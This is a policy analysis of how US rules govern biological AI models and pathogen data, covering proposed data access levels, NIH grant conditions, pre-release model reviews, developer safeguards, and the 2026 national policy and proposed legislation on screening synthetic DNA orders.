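The tests also measured performance on computer benchmarks, not whether anyone could make a more dangerous virus. A model that scores badly on viruses is probably less useful to an attacker, but nobody has established how much less useful it would be in a laboratory.

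### Who would decide

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write the rules, including which virus families, data types and quantities belong at each level. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, ideally with a simple tool from the board. An institutional or regional committee would then check the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the board or a smaller group would review the most worrying experiments itself. Anyone who disagreed could appeal to an independent body.

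The rules would apply to everyone, including companies that take no federal money, which is the main reason the plan needs Congress.

The paper opposes having NIH run the system permanently, because an agency that funds research may not judge its risks objectively. It also criticizes how NIH handles requests for human data. Committees can take months to answer, some decisions have seemed arbitrary to scientists, and appealing is difficult or impossible. The guaranteed deadline and independent appeal are meant to avoid these problems with pathogen data.

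The current draft criticizes older dual-use policies for making scientists guess whether a result was "reasonably anticipated", and it calls for rules that leave little room for judgment. Yet it defines each of its own restricted levels as data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model something. It leaves the hardest part of the project, turning these definitions into objective rules, to the board. The antibody example above shows why this is hard, because measurements of the same kind could go into BDL-3 or BDL-4 depending on whether officials think a family of viruses has pandemic potential.

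One proposal is for NIH to write a first version of the data rules itself if Congress doesn't act quickly, as NIH did with biosafety rules in the 1970s. NIH already has access committees, user agreements and a security standard that it could adapt, but it has no rule identifying which pathogen data should be subject to them.

### Costs and gaps

Bloomfield and colleagues accept that existing data is already public, so they cover only newly created data. That makes BDL-1 hard to justify for sequences, at least for well-studied viruses. Developers could still train on the older genomes in GenBank, so restricting new ones would burden scientists and do little to limit models.

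The higher levels are easier to justify because functional data takes expertise and laboratory time to produce, while the computing power and coding skills needed for AI are becoming easier to obtain. If Lynda Stuart is right that the data needed to design a highly transmissible virus doesn't exist, officials can still set rules before someone publishes it.

Restrictions could also slow vaccine development. According to Chan and colleagues, researchers used protein models during the COVID-19 pandemic to predict how well variants would do and whether they would escape immunity, and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Much of the new data for such work would fall into the higher levels. Bloomfield and colleagues reply that legitimate researchers would still have access, and that officials should lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak.

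This exception would help vaccine developers once an outbreak is under way, but disease surveillance has to start earlier. A laboratory that finds an unusual flu virus on a poultry farm may need to compare it with other laboratories' measurements before anyone knows whether there is an outbreak. Officials also couldn't restrict the data again after the emergency. The harm from the restrictions would depend largely on how fast the committees worked, and NIH's record with human data suggests that the promised deadlines would be hard to meet. Exchanging virus sequences between countries raises further problems, which fall under the World Health Organization's work.

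Small laboratories would struggle with the cost, as the security standard for human data suggests. COGR warned its member universities that this standard was much stricter than NIH's previous requirements. At Washington University in St. Louis, *NIST SP 800-171 Compliance for Controlled-Access Data Security* requires the center or department to pay to build and maintain a compliant facility, which also needs an outside review every three years. The university's ordinary accounts with the major cloud providers don't meet the standard, so researchers can't keep the data there.

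The medical informatics association AMIA (2026) made a similar complaint in March about NIH's proposal for human data. It asked the agency to avoid prescriptive security standards that burden institutions with few resources, and to support AI development inside controlled environments. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that Congress fund a shared research environment, with user fees covering its running costs. Universities would not each have to build their own, but small laboratories would still have to pay the fees, and AI training can use a lot of computing time.

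US rules wouldn't stop a laboratory in another country from publishing the same measurements. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that their framework can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopts something similar. They expect governments to cooperate because no country benefits from spreading dangerous capabilities, and they cite the Human Genome Project as a precedent for agreeing on data rules. But that project's members agreed to share data, which is easier than agreeing to withhold it. A country that expected others to cheat might reasonably keep its own data open, or keep it secret and train its own models on it.

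Even partial controls could be useful if they covered the laboratories that produce most of the functional data. Bloomfield and colleagues think such controls could also make publishing models safer, since a model's weights are less worrying when the data needed to make the model dangerous is hard to get. This gives supporters of open models a reason to accept some limits on data.

NIH's AI plans currently emphasize making more data available. NIH (2026) announced in October that it was working with the Department of Energy, the research organization Biohub and others on data for models that predict how cells respond to disease and treatment. That work concerns human biology, so it doesn't conflict with controls on a small amount of pathogen data. The people preparing the data could mark anything that belongs in a higher level as they organize it, which would take much less work than searching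 for it after publication.

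## What governs the release of a finished model

NIH does not appear to make a review of misuse risks a condition of its grants for biological AI, though it could. None of its policies on biosafety, dangerous research or data sharing requires anyone to check a model before its developers publish the weights. The closest rule restricts generative models trained on controlled-access human genomes, and it exists to protect privacy. For other models, the scientists who built them decide whether to release them, and several NIH policies encourage them to share their work.

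### From a grant to a public repository

Suppose the antibody laboratory from the earlier examples wins an NIH grant to build a model that predicts which mutations would let a respiratory virus escape a new drug. It trains the model on public sequences from GenBank and on its own measurements of isolated viral proteins that can't cause disease. It has no foreign partners and uses no human genomes.

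When the laboratory applies for a grant, its lead scientist attests that the project is neither DGOF nor potential DGOF research. The university confirms this and NIH staff check it. None of them has to consider what the finished model could do, because the July 2026 policy doesn't prohibit purely computational work. If the grant also paid for risky experiments with live virus, the national panel would review those experiments, and the mitigation plan could include controls on sharing technology, which might extend to the model.

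Once a year, the laboratory sends NIH a progress report that lists what it has produced, including software, and how it is sharing the results. Suppose the model predicts escape much better than anyone expected. If the scientists want to build the variants it predicts, the July policy may require them to stop and notify NIH. They have no such duty if they only want to publish the model, and NIH may learn of the release from the next report.

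Biologists often post a manuscript online before a journal reviews it, and NIH has encouraged them to do so since 2017. The staff and volunteers of bioRxiv, the main preprint site for biology, screen submissions for material that might pose a health or biosecurity risk. They usually screen a manuscript within days and don't test any model it describes. If they rejected the manuscript, the laboratory could still post the model's weights elsewhere.

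A journal's editors and reviewers have more time and can reject the paper or ask for changes. But many journals require authors to share their code, so editors who could question a release may insist on it. Editors and reviewers also tend to become involved too late. The developers of Evo 2 released its weights with their preprint. The journal version, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, appeared in *Nature* about a year later, in March 2026. The journal's reviewers could not have reversed the release even if they had objected to it.

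NIH's public access policy requires the laboratory to make the accepted paper free to read when the journal publishes it. Its data policy covers the factual records that other scientists need to check a finding, which clearly include the laboratory's measurements. The model's weights are harder to classify, so the scientists could probably keep them private without breaking their sharing plan. But they would still have to share the measurements unless they had given a reason to restrict them, and someone else could use those measurements to train a similar model.

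Researchers can upload a model's weights in a few minutes. Their university may want to approve the license, but its licensing office mostly deals with ownership and commercial value. GitHub and Hugging Face can remove files that break their terms, but they don't require a biosecurity review before an upload.

Other people can then adapt the model, which is common in biology. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (Epoch AI, 2026) found that 253 of 1,196 recent models started from an existing one, including 58 built on ESM-2, a family of protein models. A scientist who adapts the antibody model with NIH money signs a new attestation, with the same result as the first, but someone without federal funding signs nothing. The original laboratory could forbid harmful uses in its license, but to enforce the ban it would have to discover a violation and then sue.

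### What developers do voluntarily

Some developers have set their own limits, and Evo 2 is the best-documented case. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes how the team decided to exclude viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from the model's training data. After the first Evo model was released, outside experts raised concerns, and the team worked with them on precautions for the second.

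The developers then ran three tests to see whether the exclusion had worked. First, they had the model predict the next letter of DNA in the genomes of these viruses, and it did badly. Second, they compared its scores for mutated proteins with laboratory measurements of how well those proteins function. Evo 2 was competitive with leading protein models of a similar type on bacterial and human proteins, but its scores for proteins from viruses that infect humans did not correlate with the measurements. Third, they tried to make the model write proteins from human viruses, and the results were "effectively random".

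These results are strong evidence about the model as its developers released it. But the developers chose the tests themselves, and they didn't need anyone's approval to publish the weights, the training code and a data set of 8.8 trillion letters of DNA. Brixi and colleagues acknowledge that others can partly undo such exclusions by training a released model further.

The company behind ESM3 filtered sequences from viruses and listed dangerous agents out of the open version's training data. It kept the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters, closed. The web server for AlphaFold 3, a protein-structure model, doesn't allow predictions for certain viral proteins.

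Other developers decide that their models need no such limits. *Protein Set Transformer* describes the precautions in ESM3 and AlphaFold 3 and introduces a model trained on viral proteins. The model's developers considered the ethics of releasing it and judged the biosecurity risk to be low. They reasoned that only 0.2% of the viruses in the training data infect humans and 1% infect mammals, and that the model represents whole proteins rather than the smaller units that make them up. This reasoning is sensible and more explicit than most, but no rule required anyone outside the team to check it.

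In 2024, more than 100 people, many of them academics who build biological models, signed voluntary commitments on the responsible use of AI in protein design. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) reports that the signatories promised to look for meaningful safety and security problems before releasing a system and to help develop shared testing methods. Two signatories were also co-authors of the paper.

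The commitments have had some effect, since the Evo 2 developers cite them as a reason for assessing their model before release. But a signatory who skips the assessment risks little more than embarrassment. Pannu and colleagues also point to the pressure on academics to publish, and to the difficulty of developing safety measures that nobody has standardized and few people follow.

### How common safeguards are

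In Epoch AI's first count of safeguards, fewer than 3% of more than 360 biological models had any, Villalobos and Atanasov reported in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025). They counted measures such as filtering the training data, evaluating risks, refusing dangerous requests and limiting access. The most capable models tended to have more safeguards.

The 2026 count covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Only 3.2% had a documented safeguard, and more than half of those were large general-purpose language models. Among models outside that category, the share was 1.4%, or about 17 models. About two-thirds of the 17 had extra safety training after their main training, and about a third had filtered data; some had more than one safeguard. Only 2.5% of all the models had a documented risk assessment before release. The two counts cover different sets of models, so comparing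 them can't establish whether safeguards are becoming more common.

The figures are also only a rough guide to danger. Epoch AI used a language model to extract most of the details from published papers. Its researchers checked every reported safeguard by hand, but they could have missed safeguards that the papers didn't mention. The database also has little information about models that drug companies build for their own use. Many biological models don't need safeguards, because they do things like predict whether a small molecule will bind to a drug target.

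The index by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience is more useful here because it rates what tools can do. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of 57 leading tools (23%) in the highest category and another 15 as "Amber", meaning that someone should assess them case by case. Chan and colleagues report that 61.5% of the tools in the highest category, or eight of the 13, were fully open source.

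The index also showed no correlation between how easily people could misuse a tool and how accessible it was. Developers of the more worrying tools were apparently no more careful about access than others. Some may have weighed the risks and decided that the benefits were greater, but Epoch AI's figures on risk assessments suggest that many never did so formally. The top category has only 13 tools, so a few different decisions would change the percentages a lot.

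Epoch AI found that developers had released the weights of about 23% of the models it examined, the code for running 58%, and the training data for 46%. The first figure probably understates how open the field is, because other people can retrain a small model without its weights if the code and data are public.

### Rules for general-purpose models

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models now routinely take precautions that are rare in biology. In Epoch AI's database, 95% of these models have safeguards, and developers test them for dangerous biological abilities before release as standard practice. The companies do this largely under their own policies. According to the Congressional Research Service, no federal law gave the government broad authority over AI as of November 2026. In June, Anthropic proposed that governments require frontier developers to test their models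 for catastrophic risks, reduce those risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency.

On June 2, a US executive order told agencies to develop a process for companies to voluntarily give the government access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before its planned release. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. An October 2026 Lawfare analysis describes the combined result as a licensing system in practice.

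The executive order would not affect the antibody model. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Benjamin Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) explains that the order is about cybersecurity and that its channel is for "covered frontier models". Even a university laboratory that wanted the government to examine its virus model would have no obvious way to ask under the order.

Export controls could reach further in principle, because they don't depend on federal funding. But they generally don't apply to software and information that are already public, so they are a poor fit for a model whose developers intend to post it online. Officials would have to learn about the model and act before the upload. Anthropic was able to withdraw and later restore its models only because they ran on its own systems.

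Early access of this kind would also need changes to suit biology. Benjamin Trump and colleagues call 30 days a useful period for a software release but "a poor proxy for biological readiness", because assessing a biological risk can take weeks or months.

### Reviewing a model before release

Hanke and colleagues want reviews to take place before anyone trains a model. A release review would come later, when developers can test what the model does. Both choices have drawbacks, which Benjamin Trump and colleagues explain with the Collingridge dilemma, a concept from technology studies. Officials can easily change a project early on, when they don't know enough about its effects, but they have less control by the time they know more. Control over an open-weight model ends almost completely at publication, so a review just before release is the last one that can change the outcome.

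NIH could introduce such a review through its award terms. A grant for a model trained on viruses could require the scientists to test it, send the results to a small committee and wait for an answer before publishing the weights. Universities and research institutes produce most publicly documented biological models, according to Epoch AI, so a grant condition would affect many of the developers. It would miss companies, which are far more prominent among the 72 models that Epoch AI considers notable. It would also miss foreign developers without US funding.

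Scientists would object to the delay because another group could publish a similar model while the antibody laboratory waited for a committee. The laboratory could then lose credit for two years of work, and the public would gain no protection. The best response is to review very few models and set a firm deadline. The laboratory could also protect its claim to the discovery by publishing its paper immediately and holding back only the weights. Withholding the weights would conflict with some journals' rules, but NIH could ask editors to accept a pending review as a reason for delay.

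Benjamin Trump and colleagues propose a more ambitious version, an "embargo window". It would begin when tests showed that a model had a specific worrying ability, and outside experts would use the time to prepare defenses. Their main example is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic held back a model that was good at finding flaws in software. The company gave early access to about 50 partners, who found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic then extended the program to about 150 more organizations.

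The biological equivalent of a software fix might be to update the programs that screen DNA orders, or to check that a diagnostic test still works on variants a model predicts. This work often takes longer than fixing software, and the people who could do it are spread across hospitals, universities, public health laboratories and DNA suppliers. The window would therefore close when the experts had finished an agreed task, not on a fixed date.

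The main danger is that a company could use a temporary pause to keep a valuable model to itself and its chosen partners. Benjamin Trump and colleagues warn against such a "private gatekeeping system". They want developers to publish the reason for each pause, the conditions for ending it and an account of what changed. They recommend trying the idea on a few defined problems first.

The proposal assumes that a developer has discovered something worrying. This is reasonable for a large company with a testing team, but only 2.3% of the models in Epoch AI's database had a reported risk evaluation before release. The window would never open for a university laboratory that doesn't test its model. A grant condition requiring the tests could solve this problem, so the two proposals work better together.

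### Limiting who can use a model

Developers could also release a model to only some users. *Beyond the Binary* argues for a tiered release of advanced AI, in which the degree of openness depends on safety. NTI has developed a framework for biological tools that matches levels of access to levels of risk and includes ways to verify that users have a legitimate purpose.

The laboratory might let anyone see the antibody model's predictions for viruses that pose little danger. Vaccine developers and health agencies could apply to use the rest through a website, and the laboratory would keep the weights. OpenAI runs a program of this kind, Rosalind Biodefense, for trusted developers and government partners who work on biodefense and public health. Its plan for government users includes limits on the work they may do, data protection and expert review.

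A weakness of tiered access is that someone has to decide whom to trust. A developer might choose well-known institutions in rich countries because they are easy to check, and leave out a public health laboratory in a country where an outbreak is more likely. Benjamin Trump and colleagues argue that trust should depend on a person's role, competence and accountability, and that users should include scientists in the regions most likely to suffer. The principle is good, but someone would still have to verify the credentials of unfamiliar laboratories.

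Cost is a more practical obstacle. A company can run a model on its own servers for years, while a university team may have no money to do so after its grant ends. Only 3.8% of the models in Epoch AI's database are available solely through a programming interface, which lets users send requests without downloading the model. NIH could host the few models that need restrictions, and it already has committees that approve access to human data.

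### Deciding which models need a review

All of these proposals need a rule for deciding which models they cover, and the simplest rules are often the least accurate. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI based its rule on computing power, requiring developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if the training took more than 10²³ calculations, a thousandth of its threshold for general-purpose models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The largest version of Evo 2 took about 2.25 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, more than 20 times the biological threshold.

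A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply, but it is a poor measure of risk. Epoch AI thinks progress in biological AI depends more on the amount and quality of data than on computing power. A large general model trained without data on dangerous viruses could exceed the threshold, while a small model trained on detailed measurements of one virus could fall far below it.

A rule based on training data would track the risk more closely and be almost as easy to check. It would also keep the number of reviews manageable. Of the 1,009 models whose training data Epoch AI could identify, 38 used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. Some other models will have used similar data from elsewhere, but the total is probably still a small share of the field.

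A rule that required a review of any model trained on human virus data would catch harmless models. *Protein Set Transformer* would probably need a review, although human viruses make up a tiny part of its training data. Its developer could get a quick exemption after answering a few questions, so a false alarm would do little harm. Failing to review a dangerous model would be more serious, and it could happen if the model had an ability that nobody expected from its data.

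The most accurate rule would be based on what a model can do. Pannu and colleagues recommend asking whether a model would substantially simplify or speed up work that could cause a pandemic in people, a similar outbreak in animals or plants, or other widespread environmental harm. They think the question of whether a model helps with "bioweapons planning" is too vague and works badly for anything other than chatbots. Chan and colleagues also want responsibilities to increase with a model's capabilities.

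If test results alone determine which models need a review, someone must test every candidate first, and reliable tests for many biological abilities don't exist. A more practical approach would use the training data to choose which models to test, then use the results to choose which ones need a full review or restricted access. RAND is developing a calculator that could help with the first stage. Developers would enter their model's features and release plans, and receive a risk estimate and suggested voluntary safeguards. RAND stresses that the result won't be a safety certificate.

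### Making developers liable

Another approach would let developers decide whether to release a model but make them liable if someone used it to cause harm that the developer should have foreseen. Unlike a grant condition, a liability law could cover private companies as well as universities. Victims may already be able to sue for negligence, but the attacker's decision to commit a crime would make it hard to hold the developer responsible.

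Liability is badly suited to very rare disasters. No university could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter developers who think the chance of harm is tiny. That threat could still frighten cautious scientists into withholding useful models. Supporters could reply that liability works mainly by changing behavior in advance, since insurers and university lawyers would want a risk assessment before agreeing to a release. The law could also protect developers who had passed an independent review.

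This protection would have to depend on a genuine review. Benjamin Trump and colleagues worry that a pause before release could become "a liability shield", which might happen if companies could choose their own reviewers. A narrower form of liability would be easier to introduce. If NIH made a release review a condition of its grants, a university that falsely claimed to have done one could face penalties under the False Claims Act, even if nobody misused the model.

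### The case for open release

Open models let scientists do things the developers did not plan. The Arc Institute's *Evo 2: One Year Later* describes how Fang and colleagues adapted the model to study how DNA folds inside cells, which helps determine which genes are active. It also suggests uses in farm animal genetics, such as helping breeders avoid passing on harmful mutations. Developers who approve each user in advance would probably receive few requests for uses nobody had thought of yet.

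Openness also makes it easier to check claims about a model, including claims about safety. Chan and colleagues cite studies that found weaknesses in the DNA sequences written by Evo 2, such as a failure to reproduce the long-range organization of natural genomes. Independent researchers can do such studies more easily if they can run the model themselves, since a developer that controls access can also control who tests its claims.

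Supporters of openness can also argue that holding back one model achieves little when similar ones are already public. This is often true, and a release review should consider it. But it can't justify releasing the first model with a new and dangerous ability, and each model released as an exception strengthens the argument for releasing the next. A laboratory that restricts a model can lift the restrictions a year later if the fears prove unfounded, but it can't recall weights it has already published.

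For most biological models, the benefits of openness clearly outweigh the small risk, and a review would waste time. Supporters of review mostly accept this. Models like the antibody predictor are harder cases. Restricting its weights would slow vaccine developers at least a little, and how much would depend on whether NIH or someone else paid for a well-run access system.

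## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Once a model's weights are public, its developers can't see what other people design with it. Researchers commonly order the DNA sequences they need from a commercial supplier, so the supplier is often the first outsider to see a design. Officials can therefore influence the results of computational work when DNA is ordered, even though the July 2026 policy exempts the work itself. A rule about buying DNA applies the same way whether a sequence came from a database, a scientist or an AI model.

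### What a supplier checks

Synthesis screening means checking both what a customer orders and who the customer is. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, describes how suppliers do this. Software compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If part of it matches a "sequence of concern", a stretch of DNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, the supplier looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. Suppliers also keep records, which could help investigators trace an order later.

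If the antibody laboratory from the earlier sections ordered DNA for a viral protein with some of the mutations its model predicted, the screening software would probably flag the order, because the protein would still closely resemble one from a known virus. The supplier would then confirm that the scientist works at the university and might ask what the protein is for. A virologist at an established institution should pass these checks fairly easily. Screening is therefore better at stopping buyers without such an affiliation than at stopping a reckless project in a respectable laboratory. Stopping those projects is the job of the July policy's reviewers.

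Dangerous and harmless organisms share many genes, so some matches are false alarms. Under rules the White House issued in 2024, suppliers could exempt sequences that technically counted as a concern but posed no known risk, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Even so, Gammack says screening is expensive, delays some orders and occasionally makes a company turn away a sale.

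### Designs that resemble nothing in the database

Comparing an order with known sequences works well when a threat resembles something biologists have catalogued. Gammack expects it to work less well as AI helps scientists write sequences that are longer, more complex and less obviously related to anything in nature. ESM3's fluorescent protein, whose sequence differs widely from those of its natural relatives, is a harmless example of the problem.

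The Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes computer tests in which screening software missed some protein sequences that AI had redesigned. A team led by Microsoft published the tests in *Science* in October 2025, and screening companies released fixes before the paper appeared, according to the article. It argues that screening software needs regular updates, and that someone has to fund them, test them and make sure suppliers install them.

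A more ambitious approach judges a sequence by what it does, whatever it looks like. AI models may help. The startup Radical Numerics has developed one that it says can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. But scientists still have limited ability to predict from a genome how a virus will behave in people. Software that judges function will therefore miss some dangerous sequences and flag some harmless ones, and nobody will know how often it makes these errors on truly new designs.

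### From voluntary checks to a condition of funding

Scientists showed in 2002 that they could make poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private companies began writing screening software for DNA suppliers in the mid-2000s, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), which describes the US system as a series of reactions by companies and the government. In 2009 several suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agreed to follow a common protocol for checking sequences and customers, keeping records and reporting suspicious orders (The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*).

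The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* in October 2010. The draft had received 22 responses during a 60-day comment period. A 2023 version covers synthetic nucleic acids in general, including RNA, and is addressed to users as well as suppliers. According to ASPR, it also recommends that makers of benchtop synthesizers verify their customers and check for sequences of concern before a machine produces them.

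This screening was voluntary. Gammack calls it "largely an honor system", in which a company that skips the checks may win an order that a careful competitor delays or refuses.

The Biden administration added a financial incentive for screening. On April 29, 2024, the White House released OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which President Biden had called for in his 2023 executive order on AI. It required recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the framework. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes this as a condition of the funding. The government relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied, and did not test them itself.

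Some universities went further than the framework required. From April 26, 2025, Texas A&M University's *Guidance on Purchasing of Synthetic Nucleic Acids or Synthesis Equipment* (2025) limited researchers to suppliers that had made such a statement. The rule covered all of the university's life sciences research, whoever funded it, including research abroad that the university supported.

Nine days later, Executive Order 14292 required officials to revise or replace the framework. They missed the deadline by 15 months, and in the meantime suppliers had to prepare for the next stage of a framework that officials intended to withdraw. From October 13, 2026, it was due to cover sequences that are dangerous because of their function, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. Officials had promised guidance on how to screen for these sequences, but on October 2 Ram (2026) reported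 in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that they had not issued it. Officials released the replacement framework on November 5, about three weeks after the new standard was due to begin.

### The November 2026 policy

The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening binds recipients of federal life sciences funding and their subrecipients, such as a second university that receives part of a grant. They will have to buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop machines from "Adherent Suppliers". According to NTI and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a summary from a company that trains research staff, suppliers can qualify only if they:

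- send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA or RNA) to a screener that NIST has verified
- verify who their customers are
- report flagged orders to federal authorities
- keep screening records for at least eight years

Suppliers, machine makers and outside vendors can meet the requirements jointly, so a small DNA company could hire a specialist firm to screen its orders.

The main change from 2024 is that the government will check whether screening works. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, and test screeners and suppliers with simulated attacks. The Department of Health and Human Services, working with the Department of Agriculture, will publish the list of Adherent Suppliers.

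Verified screeners will also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, while suppliers will report concerns they can't resolve. The FBI could therefore have a record of a legitimate order from the antibody laboratory. How often this happens will depend on the reporting procedures, which NIST has yet to write. Scientists who study dangerous viruses have reason to follow that work closely, since their orders are the most likely to match the list.

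The policy also covers benchtop machines, which let a laboratory make DNA without ordering it. The 2024 framework regulated their sale. Under the new policy, a machine may also run only jobs that a verified screener has authorized. Limited offline use is allowed under conditions that NIST verifies.

The requirements take effect in stages over about 340 days, ending in October 2027. The policy replaces the 2024 framework and, once fully in force, will also replace the relevant parts of the health department's 2023 guidance.

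| | HHS guidance | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy | S. 3741 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | Nobody; suppliers and users may follow it | Buyers with federal life sciences funding | Buyers with federal life sciences funding | All suppliers selling to US customers |
| Who checks the suppliers | Nobody | Mainly the suppliers themselves | NIST, HHS and the Department of Agriculture | Auditors and testers, under rules from the Commerce Department |
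| Main penalty | None | Risk to funding | Loss of funding, up to five years without eligibility | Civil fines |

The rule may also cover purchases that a federally funded university makes with other money, because NTI and CITI Program both describe the duty as falling on the recipient of the funds. The NIH Guidelines work this way for engineered DNA. NTI lists privately funded laboratories among those the policy doesn't cover, though it may mean only laboratories at institutions with no federal money. A university can avoid the question by applying one rule to everybody, as Texas A&M does.

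### What NIH has to do

Funding agencies apply the policy to the scientists they fund. NIH's main task is to make the purchasing rule a condition of its life sciences awards and to act when a grantee breaks it. NIH issued its instructions for this policy before its guidance on the July policy, perhaps because it is much easier to explain where to buy synthetic DNA than which experiments are too dangerous.

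University purchasing offices will do much of the daily work, and can block orders from any company that isn't on the list. NIH doesn't have to inspect orders or decide which suppliers are acceptable. It will probably rely on universities to confirm that they comply, as it does for most of its conditions.

The penalties are similar to those in the July policy, and the False Claims Act also applies. NIH is unlikely to cut off a university's funding because a student ordered a cheap piece of DNA from a supplier the policy doesn't allow. But the university's lawyers will have to take the possibility seriously, which is presumably why the penalty exists.

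NIH can't enforce the rule until other agencies have finished their work. NIST has to write standards before it can verify a screener, suppliers need a verified screener before they can qualify, and universities need the finished list of qualified suppliers before they can buy from it. A delay at NIST would delay suppliers and universities too. If only a few suppliers had qualified by October 2027, NIH would have to choose between postponing the rule and letting it slow ordinary biology research, most of which doesn't involve pathogens.

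### How biosecurity experts judged it

Several experts welcomed the policy but listed what it leaves out. Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of a *Science* news story, reports the views of three. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said the policy would make synthetic DNA harder to misuse and the government had at least begun to act. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins considers screening necessary but only one of many measures, and would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate.

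Endy's main concern is that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time and may not get the funding for it. NTI notes that the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". This is probably the most serious weakness in the near term, because without NIST's tests the government would be trusting suppliers' own statements, as it did under the old system.

Esvelt also finds some of the wording too loose, including the rule on minimum length, and expects the policy to create a lot of work for biosafety officers. Biosafety staff at the 2024 workshop in Reno had already complained of new duties without new funding. *Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight* (2025), written before the new policy came out, warned that sequence-based oversight could overburden institutions with few resources. The purchasing rule should take less work than the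 2024 policy on pathogens would have, since staff mostly have to consult a list. It could still be a heavy burden for a small college that owns a benchtop machine and has nobody to manage its connection to a screener.

Gronvall raised the question of machines that laboratories already own. The policy's requirements cover new machines, and it encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buybacks for older ones but does not require them to. Staff of Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds biosecurity work, write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full time on securing benchtop machines.

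Sentinel Bio's staff are among the strongest supporters of screening, and Alexanian spent several years building an open-source screening tool. They call the policy a big step. By 2030, they want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. But they also write that recent technical advances have forced them to change their strategy, and that screening could one day become less reliable than they had hoped. To prepare for this, they are starting a second program on other parts of the supply chain, such as contract laboratories and live pathogens.

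Esvelt and NTI object that the policy binds only those who take federal money, and Gronvall objects that it applies only in the United States. Officials wrote that agencies should carry out the policy in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI points out that the policy includes no mechanism for doing this.

Esvelt hopes that suppliers will screen everyone anyway. Companies that sell to both universities and private firms seem likely to do so, because running two systems would be awkward and the largest suppliers already screen voluntarily. A company with only private customers is much less likely to, because it would pay for screening and gain nothing. Someone who wanted to avoid scrutiny would have a reason to prefer that company. The funding rule therefore works best on university scientists, who were already the easiest customers to check.

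If a startup with no federal money downloaded the antibody laboratory's model, designed its own variants and ordered the DNA, the screening policy would not apply to the purchase.

### The bill that would bind every supplier

The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) would direct the secretary of commerce to require suppliers to screen their orders and customers. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it on January 29, 2026, with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, the requirement would apply to every supplier selling to US customers, and the government would check compliance through audits and simulated attacks. Any lawful supplier that the startup in the example above ordered from would then have to screen the order.

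The bill would also set up a "sandbox" at NIST for testing biosecurity tools. It would require the executive branch to review federal authority over biosecurity, plan how to streamline oversight and close gaps, and begin carrying out the plan within existing law (Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). That review could eventually matter more for AI models than the screening rules, because it would be a chance to ask which agency, if any, is responsible for those models.

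Under a bill introduced in Congress, violations could cost an individual up to $500,000 and an organization up to $750,000, according to *Congress Introduces Bill to Federally Control DNA Used to Create Pandemic Pathogens* by Fleetwood, a newsletter writer. Fleetwood portrays the bill as permanent federal control over genetic material that laboratories also need for vaccines. The concern is partly fair, because Commerce would decide which sequences the bill covers, and a badly drawn list could delay urgent work. But the bill would require orders to be screened, which suppliers already do for vaccine laboratories every day.

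The industry has asked for such a law. On June 3, 2026, researchers, former White House officials and national security experts published an open letter calling for mandatory screening and recordkeeping (GEN's *Open Letter* (2026)). The signatories included leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Under such a law, careful suppliers would no longer lose orders to careless ones. The AI companies also have an interest in it, since DNA makers, not they, would bear the cost of compliance.

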